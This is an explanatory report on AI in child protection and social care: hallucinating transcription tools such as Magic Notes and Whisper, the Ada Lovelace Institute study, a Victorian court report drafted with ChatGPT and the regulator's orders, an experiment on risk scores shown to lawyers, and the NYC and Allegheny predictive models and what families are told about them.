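Speech recognition software can add things that nobody said. Fortune (2024) described a recording in which the speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, added a passage about him killing a number of people. Developers said such inventions tended to come during pauses, background noise or music, all of which are common on a home visit. Transcription has become much more accurate in recent years, but researchers have found that the tools can still do worse with some accents, speech impediments and people speaking a second language.

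The choice of template also affects what the notes include. Morgan said the template for general meetings would produce a draft that mentioned the weather and whether Liverpool had won at the weekend, while the one for formal supervision would leave these out. Leaving out small talk is helpful in an office, but on a home visit it could remove important information. For example, a child who mentions that the dog now lives at Grandad's may be telling the worker that a parent has moved out.

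### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The institute published its study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools in adult or children's services, and the rest with managers and technical experts. The interviews took place from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. The researchers sorted the responses by theme, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). A study like this can show what kinds of mistake occur, but not how often. It also relies on staff to describe how families reacted.

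Most interviewees said the tools saved time, and some called them life-changing. People who had worked into the night for years could finish at five. But even enthusiasts had seen the software make things up. In the most serious example, the software wrote in a draft that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The worker noticed the passage and deleted it before it reached the council's system. CARE says that similar false warnings have been reported in official records.

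Other mistakes got through. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a worker who had seen wrong names on a child's file, and a passage about someone's cat. Another interviewee described a draft that dwelt on irrelevant details when the important point was that the parents' arguments distressed a child. Several found the language too formal, and one called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

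Interviewees checked the drafts in very different ways. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the case system. Others went line by line and saved no time. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by a member of the institute's staff, gives a similar range, from minutes to hours. None of the interviewees thought their own records contained uncorrected mistakes, though some had seen possible ones in colleagues' work. Either the researchers happened to speak to the careful workers, or some interviewees were missing their own errors. Call screeners in Allegheny County could also misjudge how much a tool affected them.

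Careful reading catches invented content more easily than omissions, since nothing on the page looks wrong when a fact is missing. Bias in summaries is even harder to spot. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Each summary might seem reasonable to the worker who checked it, so the council or the supplier would need to compare many summaries to find the pattern.

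### Who answers for a mistake

In practice, social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, according to the institute's report, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Suppliers told the researchers that a professional would review every draft, and the workers accepted this review as part of their ethical duty. They were less sure about data protection, which they worried about but generally left to the council and the supplier.

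This division makes some sense, because only the worker was in the room. But the worker does not choose the software or decide how many families to visit in a day. One manager wanted to test whether staff with the tool could make two home visits a day instead of one, and others considered or set minimum numbers of people to see. A worker who approves a false statement because the timetable allowed only two minutes for checking could still face professional or legal consequences. The institute's researchers thought it was unclear whether the council or the companies that make the underlying models should bear some of the responsibility.

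### How much time do the tools save?

As prime minister, Keir Starmer claimed that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork" (quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*). Councils and Beam have published similar and larger figures.

| Where | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset, children's services | About 11 hours a week for practitioners | Reports from a trial with 20 staff, including business support |
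| Dumfries and Galloway, adult protection | Up to nine hours a week | Staff reports and council data from a pilot |
| Swindon, adult services | 63% less administrative time | A four-month pilot, which the supplier calls an independent evaluation |
| 17 councils in England and Scotland | From half of writing time to almost nothing | The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews |

Somerset Council also says that 95% of the staff in its trial wanted to keep the tool. This is good evidence that the tool made work easier, but people are poor at estimating how many hours a new tool has saved them. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. Those 300 are presumably the people who found it most useful, so the council cannot assume that the other 800 would save as much time. Morgan planned to wait until the tool had been in full use for a year and then repeat an earlier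 study of how staff spend their time, which should give a better estimate of the hours saved.

The 63% figure for Swindon appears in Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* and in the government's publicity. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), the time to write up an assessment under the Care Act, the law on adult social care, fell from 4 hours to 1.5, a drop of 62.5%. The 63% therefore seems to describe the time spent writing up one kind of assessment, but a reader could easily mistake it for a cut in all of a social worker's paperwork.

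The average assessment conversation in Swindon also fell from 90 minutes to 30. The government counts this as a benefit, although the usual argument for these tools is that they give workers more time with people. Some of the drop could be time that workers used to spend writing. Morgan had heard that note-taking took up 30% to 40% of the time in some complex meetings. But cutting 40% from a 90-minute conversation would still leave 54 minutes, 24 more than the new average. Workers may also have asked fewer questions, or the cases in the pilot may have been simpler.

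None of these figures measures how well the workers checked their drafts. Suppose a note takes an hour to write by hand. A worker who glances at the draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes, while one who spends 50 minutes correcting it saves only ten. An evaluation that counts only time will rate the first worker as more successful. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers found that most councils focused on efficiency when they evaluated the tools, though a few had studied the quality of records and involved people with experience of care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

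How the saved time is used also matters. One council adopted a tool to clear its backlog, and its social workers were disappointed to be handling more cases in the same long hours. In another, a worker used the time to message children about ordinary things such as their day at school. Beam says that Kent, which has extended the tool to 1,100 staff, could now study whether they use the time to do more assessments or to work less after hours.

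### Listening, writing and remembering

Apart from saving time, the best-supported benefit is that workers can give people more attention during meetings. Workers across the institute's interviews said they felt more present when they did not have to write or look at a laptop. In Coram's *Kingston Council’s integration of Magic Notes* (2025), a senior social worker describes being able to keep eye contact and reflect during the conversation. Kingston Council and Beam wrote that account, so it was unlikely to include an unhappy user, but the institute's interviewees described the same change. An adult's attention may matter a great deal to a child who is talking about something frightening.

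A transcript also keeps the child's exact words. Morgan said his notes became shorter and less detailed as he got busier over his career. A worker with a transcript can ask the software to find and quote everything a child said about one subject. But if the draft turns "Dad went mental and I hid" into a formal sentence about witnessing parental conflict, and the worker does not restore the original, the child's words will be lost when the supplier deletes the transcript.

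Writing a note after a visit also gives a worker time to think. The worker has to decide what mattered, and may realise only then that the mother answered every question addressed to her son. Katri Ylönen, a Finnish lecturer in social services, makes this point in Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, and argues that the software records what people said but misses non-verbal signs, such as whether someone looked ill or anxious. A worker could say these observations aloud for the recording, but many interpretations take shape only afterwards. On a child protection visit, a worker can also hardly say in front of a father that his daughter seems afraid of him.

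In the Mie case, an accurate transcript of the doorstep conversation would have included the mother's reassurances but would not have shown what the workers had failed to look at.

Some British social workers record their own observations in the car after a visit, sometimes because the family did not want to be recorded, and let the software tidy them up. They still have to decide what to say, so this probably preserves more of their thinking than editing a finished draft does. But the worry that AI notes reduce reflection and the hope that they improve listening both rest on what practitioners say. A council could test both by randomly choosing which visits staff write up without AI. It could then ask the workers a month later what they remember, and have experienced supervisors judge the analysis in each note without knowing how it was written.

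### Consent with a phone on the table

Morgan said that few families in Dumfries and Galloway had objected. Those who refused were parents or carers, and he suspected that children were more likely to go along with the request because of the difference in power. Workers use pen and paper if someone refuses, and they can switch the phone off partway through a conversation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees also reported little resistance, but some were uneasy about whether children could meaningfully consent. Children who had been through police interviews were sometimes uncomfortable with a recording device in the room. Other workers said discussing consent was almost pointless in a crisis, when a family needed help at once. A worker trying to practise in a trauma-informed way would have to be ready to put the phone away without waiting for the child to object.

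Families do not always have a choice about whether the tool is used. When the council holds a meeting in its own offices, such as one to plan a child's care, staff tell people about the tool but do not ask permission. The council relies on its legal power to use personal data for a public task, as it did when staff used dictaphones.

The information families get beforehand is not always balanced. A leaflet from Magic Notes tells them that the tool transcribes meetings "accurately and unbiasedly" and makes a reliable record of every element of the conversation, but some workers have found invented passages in their drafts. The leaflet also says that the conversation is only used to help the social worker and isn't shared. At the webinar, someone asked whether people could trust that recordings were not being used to train the AI. Morgan answered "probably no" and said that training could be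 appropriate if it adapted the tool to a worker's style. He does not speak for Beam and may have meant only this kind of adaptation, but a family deciding whether to agree would want a clear answer.

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) tested public views of these tools with 1,127 carers in England. Each read one of three randomly assigned accounts of an assessment of someone's care needs. The social worker took notes by hand in the first, used an AI tool and checked its summary in the second, and used an AI tool with no mention of a check in the third.

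When no check was mentioned, participants rated the process much worse on almost everything, including fairness and respect. When a check was mentioned, they thought the tool gave a better basis for a fair decision than handwritten notes and made the process more transparent, but they rated it lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. In written comments, most gave cautious support but wanted reassurance about checking and consent. A minority, including many of the older participants, opposed any use of AI in social care.

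The participants were imagining an assessment that leads to help. A parent under investigation for abuse has more to fear from a mistake and might react differently. Participants also knew only whether a social worker had checked the summary, and might have been less reassured if they had learned that the check took two minutes.

### A child's file, years later

Adults who spent time in care often ask to see their records, because the file may be the only account of why they left home or who looked after them. Morgan believes they will now find a fuller account. That would be an improvement for someone whose old file has only three lines about a visit they remember vividly.

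But such a reader is also the person least able to spot a mistake. Suppose a draft had falsely recorded that a mother had suicidal thoughts, and a hurried social worker had approved it. Her son might read it at 25 and rethink his whole childhood. By then the transcript would no longer exist, and the social worker might not remember the visit. Keeping every recording for decades would make it possible to check the note, but the council would then hold hours of audio from inside people's homes. In many cases, a better safeguard would be to show the note to parents and older children soon after the visit, so they could correct it while everyone still remembered the conversation. Workers would have to take care when a child had said something that a parent should not see.

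The institute's researchers want to make it easier for decision-makers to tell when AI has helped to write a record. They also recommend that councils list their tools in the government's public register of algorithms. People could then look up which tools a council uses, but readers would need a label on the note itself to know which words to question.

### Software that reads the notes

Notes are also becoming input for other software. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* tested whether language models could track a family's progress from notes. Some of the researchers worked at the Canadian agency they studied, which was worried that caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long.

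The team first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, to find themes shared by the goals in families' service plans and caseworkers' regular notes. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to identify which notes in a smaller set contained information relevant to the goals. The researchers labelled the same notes by hand and compared the results. Finally, they used the model to identify which of the earlier themes appeared in the relevant and irrelevant notes. They ran the models locally because the records were sensitive.

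The tools could help to signal that a case was progressing or had departed from its plan. They failed to detect the kinds of cases that needed a social worker's trained judgement, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The objective of a plan was for a child to grow up with parents who handled conflict in a healthy way, and the planned activity was for a family member to learn to control his anger. Software can easily find a note that he attended a class, but it would have more trouble recognising that things were getting worse from a note that the children went quiet when he came home.

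Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might make that connection. But no model can detect the children's silence if the notes don't mention it, and an AI transcription tool would not have recorded it. If both kinds of software were used, the transcription tool could leave out what the worker saw, and the model reading the notes could then treat the gap as a sign that all was well.

The British social workers interviewed by Wassall et al. (2024) unanimously opposed algorithmic decision systems in social work, but were interested in other uses of AI if developers involved them in the design. In design sessions cited in the Canadian paper, caseworkers who help homeless people wanted tools to help them make better use of their old notes. Morgan's council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to build its template. This modest form of participation gives staff some influence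 over the language that others complained about.

### Guidance after the rollout

Most councils that use these tools adopted them before there was any national guidance. The Department for Education and a second government department published England's first, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), on 20 November 2026. This non-statutory guidance covers children's and adults' services. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". If councils act on that, individual workers will carry less of the burden that the Ada Lovelace Institute described. The guidance also lists searching complex case histories as a possible use, so gaps in the notes may soon be a problem in England too.

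The professional bodies have so far mainly provided information. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned the Open University to review research on AI in social work, and the review covered 119 articles and 44 other documents. In February 2026, the British Association of Social Workers' Professional Social Work Magazine reported the institute's warning about the legal risk to members, but the article did not set out a policy of the association. In Scotland, Morgan pointed to the professional code, which requires accurate records however a worker produces them. He expected a national framework on AI in health and social care in March 2026, by which time he thought at least 25 Scottish councils were already using transcription tools.

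Local rules still conflict. Some councils ban the tools in statutory work, while Dumfries and Galloway uses them for the first discussions about a child protection referral. Some police forces doubt the tools' accuracy and have banned them from meetings between officers, social workers and children. A social worker may therefore record a conversation with a child at home but have to take notes by hand when the police join a later one. If the case reaches court, the judge may receive both kinds of notes with nothing to show which ones software drafted.

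## Victoria, Australia: a court report drafted with ChatGPT

In 2023 the Children's Court in Victoria, Australia, received a report that a child protection worker had drafted with help from ChatGPT. The report did not disclose this. It cited a doll as evidence of good parenting, though the young child's father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), investigated the case. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how the text got past the people who were supposed to check it.

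### The doll in the report

The child's parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of learning this, the state's child protection service decided that the child was at unacceptable risk and applied to the court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The service then needed a final order for the long term, so in about September 2023 the worker wrote a protection application report to support one.

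A report of this kind sets out the events that led to the application, the family's strengths, the worker's assessment of the risks, and a recommendation. The court relies on it to decide whether the child needs protection and what order to make.

The worker's report first described how the father had used the doll. Later it counted the same doll among the family's strengths, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring, supportive parenting. The government department that runs the service told OVIC that the wording understated the risk of sexual and psychological harm, which might lead staff to do too little to protect a child.

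Neither the department nor the regulator could see the worker's exchange with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly why the report described the doll as a strength. OVIC concluded that the worker had entered information about the case and that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. The format of the report may have contributed. If a worker pastes in a list of facts that includes a toy and asks for a paragraph on the family's strengths, a chatbot may well praise the parents for providing toys.

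### What the worker entered

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. They denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names and checked the results. But colleagues said the worker had shown them how to use ChatGPT by typing in clients' names.

OVIC found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had given ChatGPT names and other personal information about the mother, father, carer and child. The suspicious passages were full of names, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back afterwards. A worker careful enough to do that would probably also have noticed what the report said about the doll. The inference is reasonable, but nobody could confirm it, because the department's logs showed only that an employee had visited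 the ChatGPT website, without recording what the employee typed, and the worker resigned before the department could investigate fully.

Even removing the names might not have protected the family, since other details of a case can identify people. The court's decision did not change, but the family was still harmed. When the department told the mother, father and carer what had happened, they variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed.

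### Why the sign-off failed

The worker who used ChatGPT was also the first person to check its output. The team manager then reviewed the report and signed it off. Neither stopped the report, although its two passages about the doll contradicted each other. A manager who compared them could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

It would still have helped the manager to know which sentences ChatGPT had written. A manager who believes that a caseworker wrote every sentence will mostly check whether the caseworker's judgement is sound, and may not consider that a sentence might have no judgement behind it. Team members had known for three or four months, possibly longer, that the worker was using ChatGPT, but the report did not mark which sentences the software had written.

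About a week after the service submitted the report, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer found its language odd and its risk assessment inadequate. Staff then looked more closely and found American spelling, needlessly elaborate phrases and sentences that made no sense. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one.

According to OVIC, the faulty report did not change any decision about the child by the service or the court. That is weak evidence that courts catch such mistakes, because the child had already left the parents' care and the department's own lawyer raised concerns about the report. Errors would also be harder for a lawyer to spot today, because newer models are probably less likely to make such a crude mistake and a worker can ask for Australian spelling.

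### A hundred suspicious cases

Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, in documents that included court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. ChatGPT use was only suspected in these cases, because the reviewers also found poor work in the unit that had nothing to do with AI, and they sometimes disagreed about whether AI explained a bad passage. They thought none of these documents had the same potential as the worker's court report to affect an assessment of risk, and OVIC agreed after seeing nine examples.

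One of those examples describes a family's home with empty pizza boxes, stained carpets and overflowing "trash cans", a term few Australians use. If the worker had typed only that the house was messy, ChatGPT could have made up details like the pizza boxes, even though they read like things somebody saw. Invented details like these could count against parents, unlike the doll passage, which made parents look better than they were.

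Across the whole department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, opened the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023. Many of them may never have entered anything about a family, and the figure leaves out use on personal phones. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask how they used such tools. Only ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation and writing documents.

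### What the regulator ordered

Victoria's privacy principles require public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both duties. The department had general policies on technology and privacy, and had mentioned the risks of generative AI at three sessions for managers in May 2023. But it had no rules specific to ChatGPT, no training on it for ordinary staff, and no technical barrier to using it.

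In October 2023 the department issued guidance telling staff not to enter client information into public AI tools or use them for child protection queries. The regulator thought the content was broadly suitable, but that the guidance was not enough because the department could not check whether staff followed it. The regulator therefore held the employer responsible for managing the tool. In the British councils that the Ada Lovelace Institute studied, that responsibility fell mainly on individual social workers.

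The regulator's compliance notice, dated 3 September 2024, gave the department six orders:

| Order | Date |
|---|---|
| Tell child protection staff not to use public AI text tools for work | By 24 September 2024, after an extension |
| Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly | 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| Scan regularly for similar new tools so that it can block them | Same period |
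| Prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot | Same period |
| Notify the regulator as it carries out each of these steps | On completion |
| Report on how well the measures work | March and September, 2025 and 2026 |

Ignoring the notice would be a criminal offence. The list of blocked tools leaves out AI features built into common search engines, and blocking websites on the department's network does not stop anyone from using them on a phone at home. The department can ask the regulator to lift some of the restrictions early if it has strong evidence that other safeguards would work. In its investigation report, OVIC accepted that the risks could change if language models get much better at understanding context.

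The department accepted that it had breached both principles and promised to make all reasonable efforts to comply on time. It also called the case an isolated incident and argued that the investigation had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that the investigation had found such use.

There is little public evidence of what the department has done since. On 16 October 2024, the minister for children told parliament that the department had assured her it was implementing the regulator's requirements (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024). She did not guarantee, when asked, that it had identified every document staff might have drafted with AI. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) repeats the findings and orders but does not cover how well the blocks have worked.

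The regulator, OVIC, still cites the case as a warning in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), which advises that an organisation collects new personal information whenever it uses such a tool to generate information about someone. On this view, invented details such as the pizza boxes are personal information about the family, and the department has to take reasonable steps to make sure that information is accurate.

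### The caseworker as a witness

A caseworker may have to defend a report in court, where a parent's lawyer could ask when the caseworker saw the pizza boxes, which room they were in, and whether there is a photograph. A caseworker who saw them can answer from memory or notes, but if ChatGPT added them, the truthful answer is that nobody saw them, and the judge should ignore that part of the report. The lawyer may not think to ask, though, unless they know that software helped write the report.

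To take part properly in the proceedings, parents, children and their lawyers therefore need to know which statements record what a person saw or heard, and need a chance to question that person. They could not tell from a general notice that the author used AI whether to doubt the detail about the pizza boxes. The caseworker's original notes would be more useful, because a lawyer could compare them with the finished report.

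Keeping the prompts and the software's replies would also help. In the Victorian case, only the worker's own ChatGPT account would have shown them. An employer can keep better records with a tool it controls. New Zealand's corrections department can search and export what staff type into Copilot, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'*. Some staff there still broke the rules on using it, and the broadcaster RNZ understood that they had drafted formal reports with AI.

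Questioning the author might not have exposed the error in the doll passage. The mistake made the parents look better, so their lawyers had little reason to challenge it. The child had the most to lose but was too young to read the report, so someone acting for the child would have had to notice.

### What courts say about AI

Australian courts have started to write rules on AI, but much of the guidance concerns lawyers. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia has a practice direction on the use of AI, listed in UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (March 2026). Victoria's child protection applications go instead to the state's Children's Court, which does not appear to have published a rule on AI-assisted reports.

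The Supreme Court of Victoria issued AI guidelines in 2024 and has since added a practice note. The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* reports that the note covers the risks of preparing court documents with AI, possible costs orders for filing inaccurate documents, and possible sanctions for lawyers who rely on unverified output. Separate guidelines bar judges from using generative AI to make decisions.

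Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* reports that a law reform inquiry had recommended that the court give specific directions on affidavits and expert reports. Such directions would be more relevant to a caseworker's report, which combines first-hand observation with professional opinion. The inquiry also found that fewer than a third of the Victorian lawyers surveyed had read the 2024 guidelines, so publishing a rule may not change much by itself. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* describes separate guidance for barristers, from August 2025, that allows them to use AI but urges caution about clients' confidentiality and the integrity of court documents.

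Penalties so far have involved invented legal citations, which are easier to detect than invented observations because anyone can look up a court case, but not whether there were pizza boxes in a kitchen two months ago. In *Dayal*, a 2024 case in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, a lawyer submitted a document citing legal authorities that AI had invented. Mondaq's *AI and the law* reports that in August 2025 the state's legal regulator restricted the lawyer's right to practise, including by barring him from working as a principal.

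Sanctions for lawyers also do not apply directly to caseworkers. A rule for children's cases could require caseworkers to disclose AI-generated text, keep their notes and prompts, and confirm that they personally saw or heard whatever the report presents as their own observation.

### Showing risk scores to lawyers and judges

A court can correct a caseworker's mistake only if its judgement is reasonably independent of the software. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) tested whether risk scores would influence American lawyers, judges and law students with experience of child welfare or juvenile law. No court had used such scores in a child welfare case, so the experiment used written cases.

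Participants read about Jonas, a 10-year-old whose case involved neglect and possibly a lack of medical care, and Carlos, a five-year-old who might have been neglected. Both stories were based on real Texas cases in which the parties disagreed about removal. Answering as if they were the judge, participants rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to order the child into state custody, to place him in a foster home, and to leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score, were told that the model was 90% accurate, and answered the same questions again.

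In simplified form, Trail estimated:

Second answer = a + b·first answer + c·medium score + d·high score + controls + error

In the table, c and d are the differences from otherwise similar participants who saw a low score. They appear to be in points on the six-point scale.

| Decision | Jonas: medium score | Jonas: high score | Carlos: medium score | Carlos: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
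| Place in a foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Leave with mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

The scores changed people's answers, but the first answer was still the best predictor of the second. The scores barely affected how confident participants said they were. A difference of 0.8 could mean that four in five people moved one point, or that fewer people moved further. Trail concludes that a score can change the outcome of a difficult decision, but the averages do not show how many participants went from opposing removal to supporting it.

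Trail also argues that even a medium score made participants more willing to remove the child. The design cannot establish this, because every participant saw a score. The medium score may have had no effect, and the low score may have made participants less willing, which would produce the same difference. A group that answered twice without seeing a score would have settled the question.

The sample was small and included only ten judges, so the study provides little evidence on whether judges react differently from lawyers. The paper reports 255 completed responses, describes the gender of 251 participants and uses 231 in its detailed regressions. Many participants came from Florida and Texas, where Trail had worked as a foster care lawyer. The paper acknowledges that the claim of 90% accuracy exaggerated how good these tools are. The second round of questions also began by reminding participants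 of the score, which may have encouraged them to change their answers.

In a real hearing, a parent's lawyer who had access to the score could challenge it, and the judge might then give it less weight. The experiment also tested a score that everyone knew came from a model. The Children's Court in Victoria received ordinary-looking prose under a caseworker's name, so it had no reason to be as cautious as a judge might be with a computer's prediction.

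## New York City and Allegheny: what families and their lawyers are told

Every lawyer and judge in Trail's experiment knew the child's risk score, but lawyers who defend parents in New York City often don't know that a model was used in a case. The city's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has scored families under investigation since 2018. It does not tell parents, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

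### How New York picks cases for extra review

New York uses its model after an investigation has begun, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's disclosure for 2025. On day 10, the model estimates each child's chance of becoming the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. ACS ranks open cases by the highest estimate for any child in each case, and a quality assurance unit reviews those at the top, about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year.

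The reviewers look for gaps in documentation and routine practice, then follow up with the field office. ACS does not show the scores to reviewers or investigators, but anyone who knows how the unit picks cases can work out that a family under review probably scored in the top 6%. Hiding the scores therefore removes only part of their possible influence.

The city says the tool helps choose which cases to review but supports no other decisions about services or interventions. But the review can lead to such decisions. The Markup reports that a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" and tell investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman said these could include interviews with relatives, referrals to services and consultations with the agency's lawyers. An investigator might also call a child's teacher as a result of the score, without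 having seen it.

Kaufman stressed that staff, never a machine, decide on interventions, and that few cases end in removal. But ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes what happens to families, and she said an experiment was not feasible. ACS could still learn about the review's effect by comparing cases just above the cutoff for review with cases just below it, since their predicted risk is almost the same.

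The Markup obtained an internal audit of an earlier version of the model, which used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables included the mother's age, the number of siblings, a caretaker's mental health, the family's neighbourhood and the length of calls about the child. The auditors found that the model identified past cases of harm better than ACS's old criteria, such as whether the child was under one. They also thought the data contained some systemic bias. They warned that, because severe harm is rare, predictions about hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct." If that is still true, the predicted abuse will not happen in more than 1,500 of the 3,000 families reviewed each year.

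ACS has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The city describes the new inputs only as administrative data about past and current child welfare involvement, so it is unclear whether the model still uses neighbourhood or mental health. A lawyer who relied on the list of 279 variables could be challenging a model that ACS no longer uses.

### Families receiving preventive services

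At least one of the six tools ACS reported for 2025 is used outside investigations. A model introduced in February 2025 scores children whose families receive preventive services, which aim to keep children safely at home. The score, calculated about 100 days after services start, estimates the chance of another investigation that confirms maltreatment. Senior staff can then assign an ACS specialist to the family's planning conference. The city lists "Supporting Family Voice in Decision-Making" among the conference's purposes, but does not mention telling parents that a score contributed to the specialist's assignment.

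These services are formally voluntary, but not every parent feels free to refuse them. In Defector's *New York’s Use of AI for Family Policing*, a strongly critical essay, Kiara Harris says she accepted them after domestic violence because she feared ACS might otherwise take her daughter. She had hoped for diapers and other necessities, but got frequent unannounced visits to her home and her daughter's school and doctor.

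A high score can also help a family. Another model predicts which families in preventive services will apply for a place in a homeless shelter, and ACS uses it to help decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A mother whose records make her housing look more secure than it is might want to correct them, but she would first have to know about the model.

### What New York lawyers can find out

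The annual disclosures show the public that the models exist, but not whether a model affected a particular parent's case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS, told The Markup that nothing her organisation receives in discovery, when each side hands over evidence before a hearing, reveals the use of these tools. The score may be missing because ACS keeps it from investigators, who therefore can't record it in their files. Withholding the score protects investigators from bias but also makes it harder for parents to discover.

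ACS has argued that the models need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review, according to Defector. In 2023, New York State's comptroller disagreed with the city's general approach, finding that agencies had to disclose certain uses of AI but had no rules on the use itself, VICE reported. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require a civil rights audit before an agency deployed an automated decision tool. The agency would also have to tell people about the tool and let them contest the decision.

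### Who sees the Allegheny score

Allegheny County has told the public much more about its model than New York has, but it also keeps individual scores from families. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that neither parents nor their lawyers could find out the scores. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted.

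Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) already stated that only the call screener and supervisor could see the score, and that the county was considering whether to change this. In April 2026, the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still stated that the score "is not shared beyond call screening." By the end of October, the department had rewritten the page. The new version describes the tool as in use but does not say who can see the score. It does not mention a change of policy, so the 2022 finding probably still holds.

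Other places have taken different positions. In 2022, Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool. Douglas County said it would share them on request, while Oregon did not share scores from the tool it then used. The ACLU later said it knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The two Colorado counties said only what they would do, so their statements do not show that any parent had received a score.

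### Three explanations and one parent's question

In autumn 2021, Andrew and Lauren Hackney's baby daughter began refusing her bottles. Their doctor sent them to an emergency room, where the baby recovered, but Allegheny County took her into custody at seven months old. Both parents have disabilities. Frank, who later represented them, told the ABA Journal that when they asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back, the caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

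Nobody has established in court that the caseworker said this. The account also conflicts with the county's statement that caseworkers cannot see the score. The caseworker might have heard about the score from someone at the hotline or meant a different assessment, or the parents might have misunderstood. If the account is right, the reply did not answer the parents' question.

The county could have given the Hackneys three kinds of explanation:

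| Explanation | What it could tell the parents | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | It combines facts from county records to estimate a child's chance of placement within two years | The county, from its published reports |
| Why this score was high | Which facts about the family raised the estimate, and by how much | Someone with the family's data and the model's calculations |
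| Why the practitioner decided as they did | What danger the caseworker saw, on what evidence, and what would have to change | The caseworker and supervisor |

The county has disclosed most of the general information about its model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), lists the weighted variables in the second version. Richard Wexler, a prominent critic, was therefore wrong about this version when he told the ABA Journal that agencies disclose what goes into the scores but not how much each item counts. But general information about the model would not have told the Hackneys which of their own records mattered.

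To explain an individual score, someone would have to calculate how the family's facts affected it. For a model that adds weighted facts together, one simple method is:

Contribution of a fact = weight × (family's value − average value)

Suppose each earlier referral has a weight of 0.3, and a family has had four referrals while the average family has had one. The three extra referrals contribute 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. In a logistic regression, that multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome by e^0.9, or about 2.5. These numbers are invented, but a real explanation could list the largest contributions in the same way.

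A worker who sees only a score of 18 cannot tell which facts produced it, because many combinations of facts can produce an 18. Allegheny's screen showed only the highest score in a referral, so the worker might not know which child it belonged to. Staff in several agencies also only partly understood their models, so a worker's guess about the reason for a score could mislead a parent.

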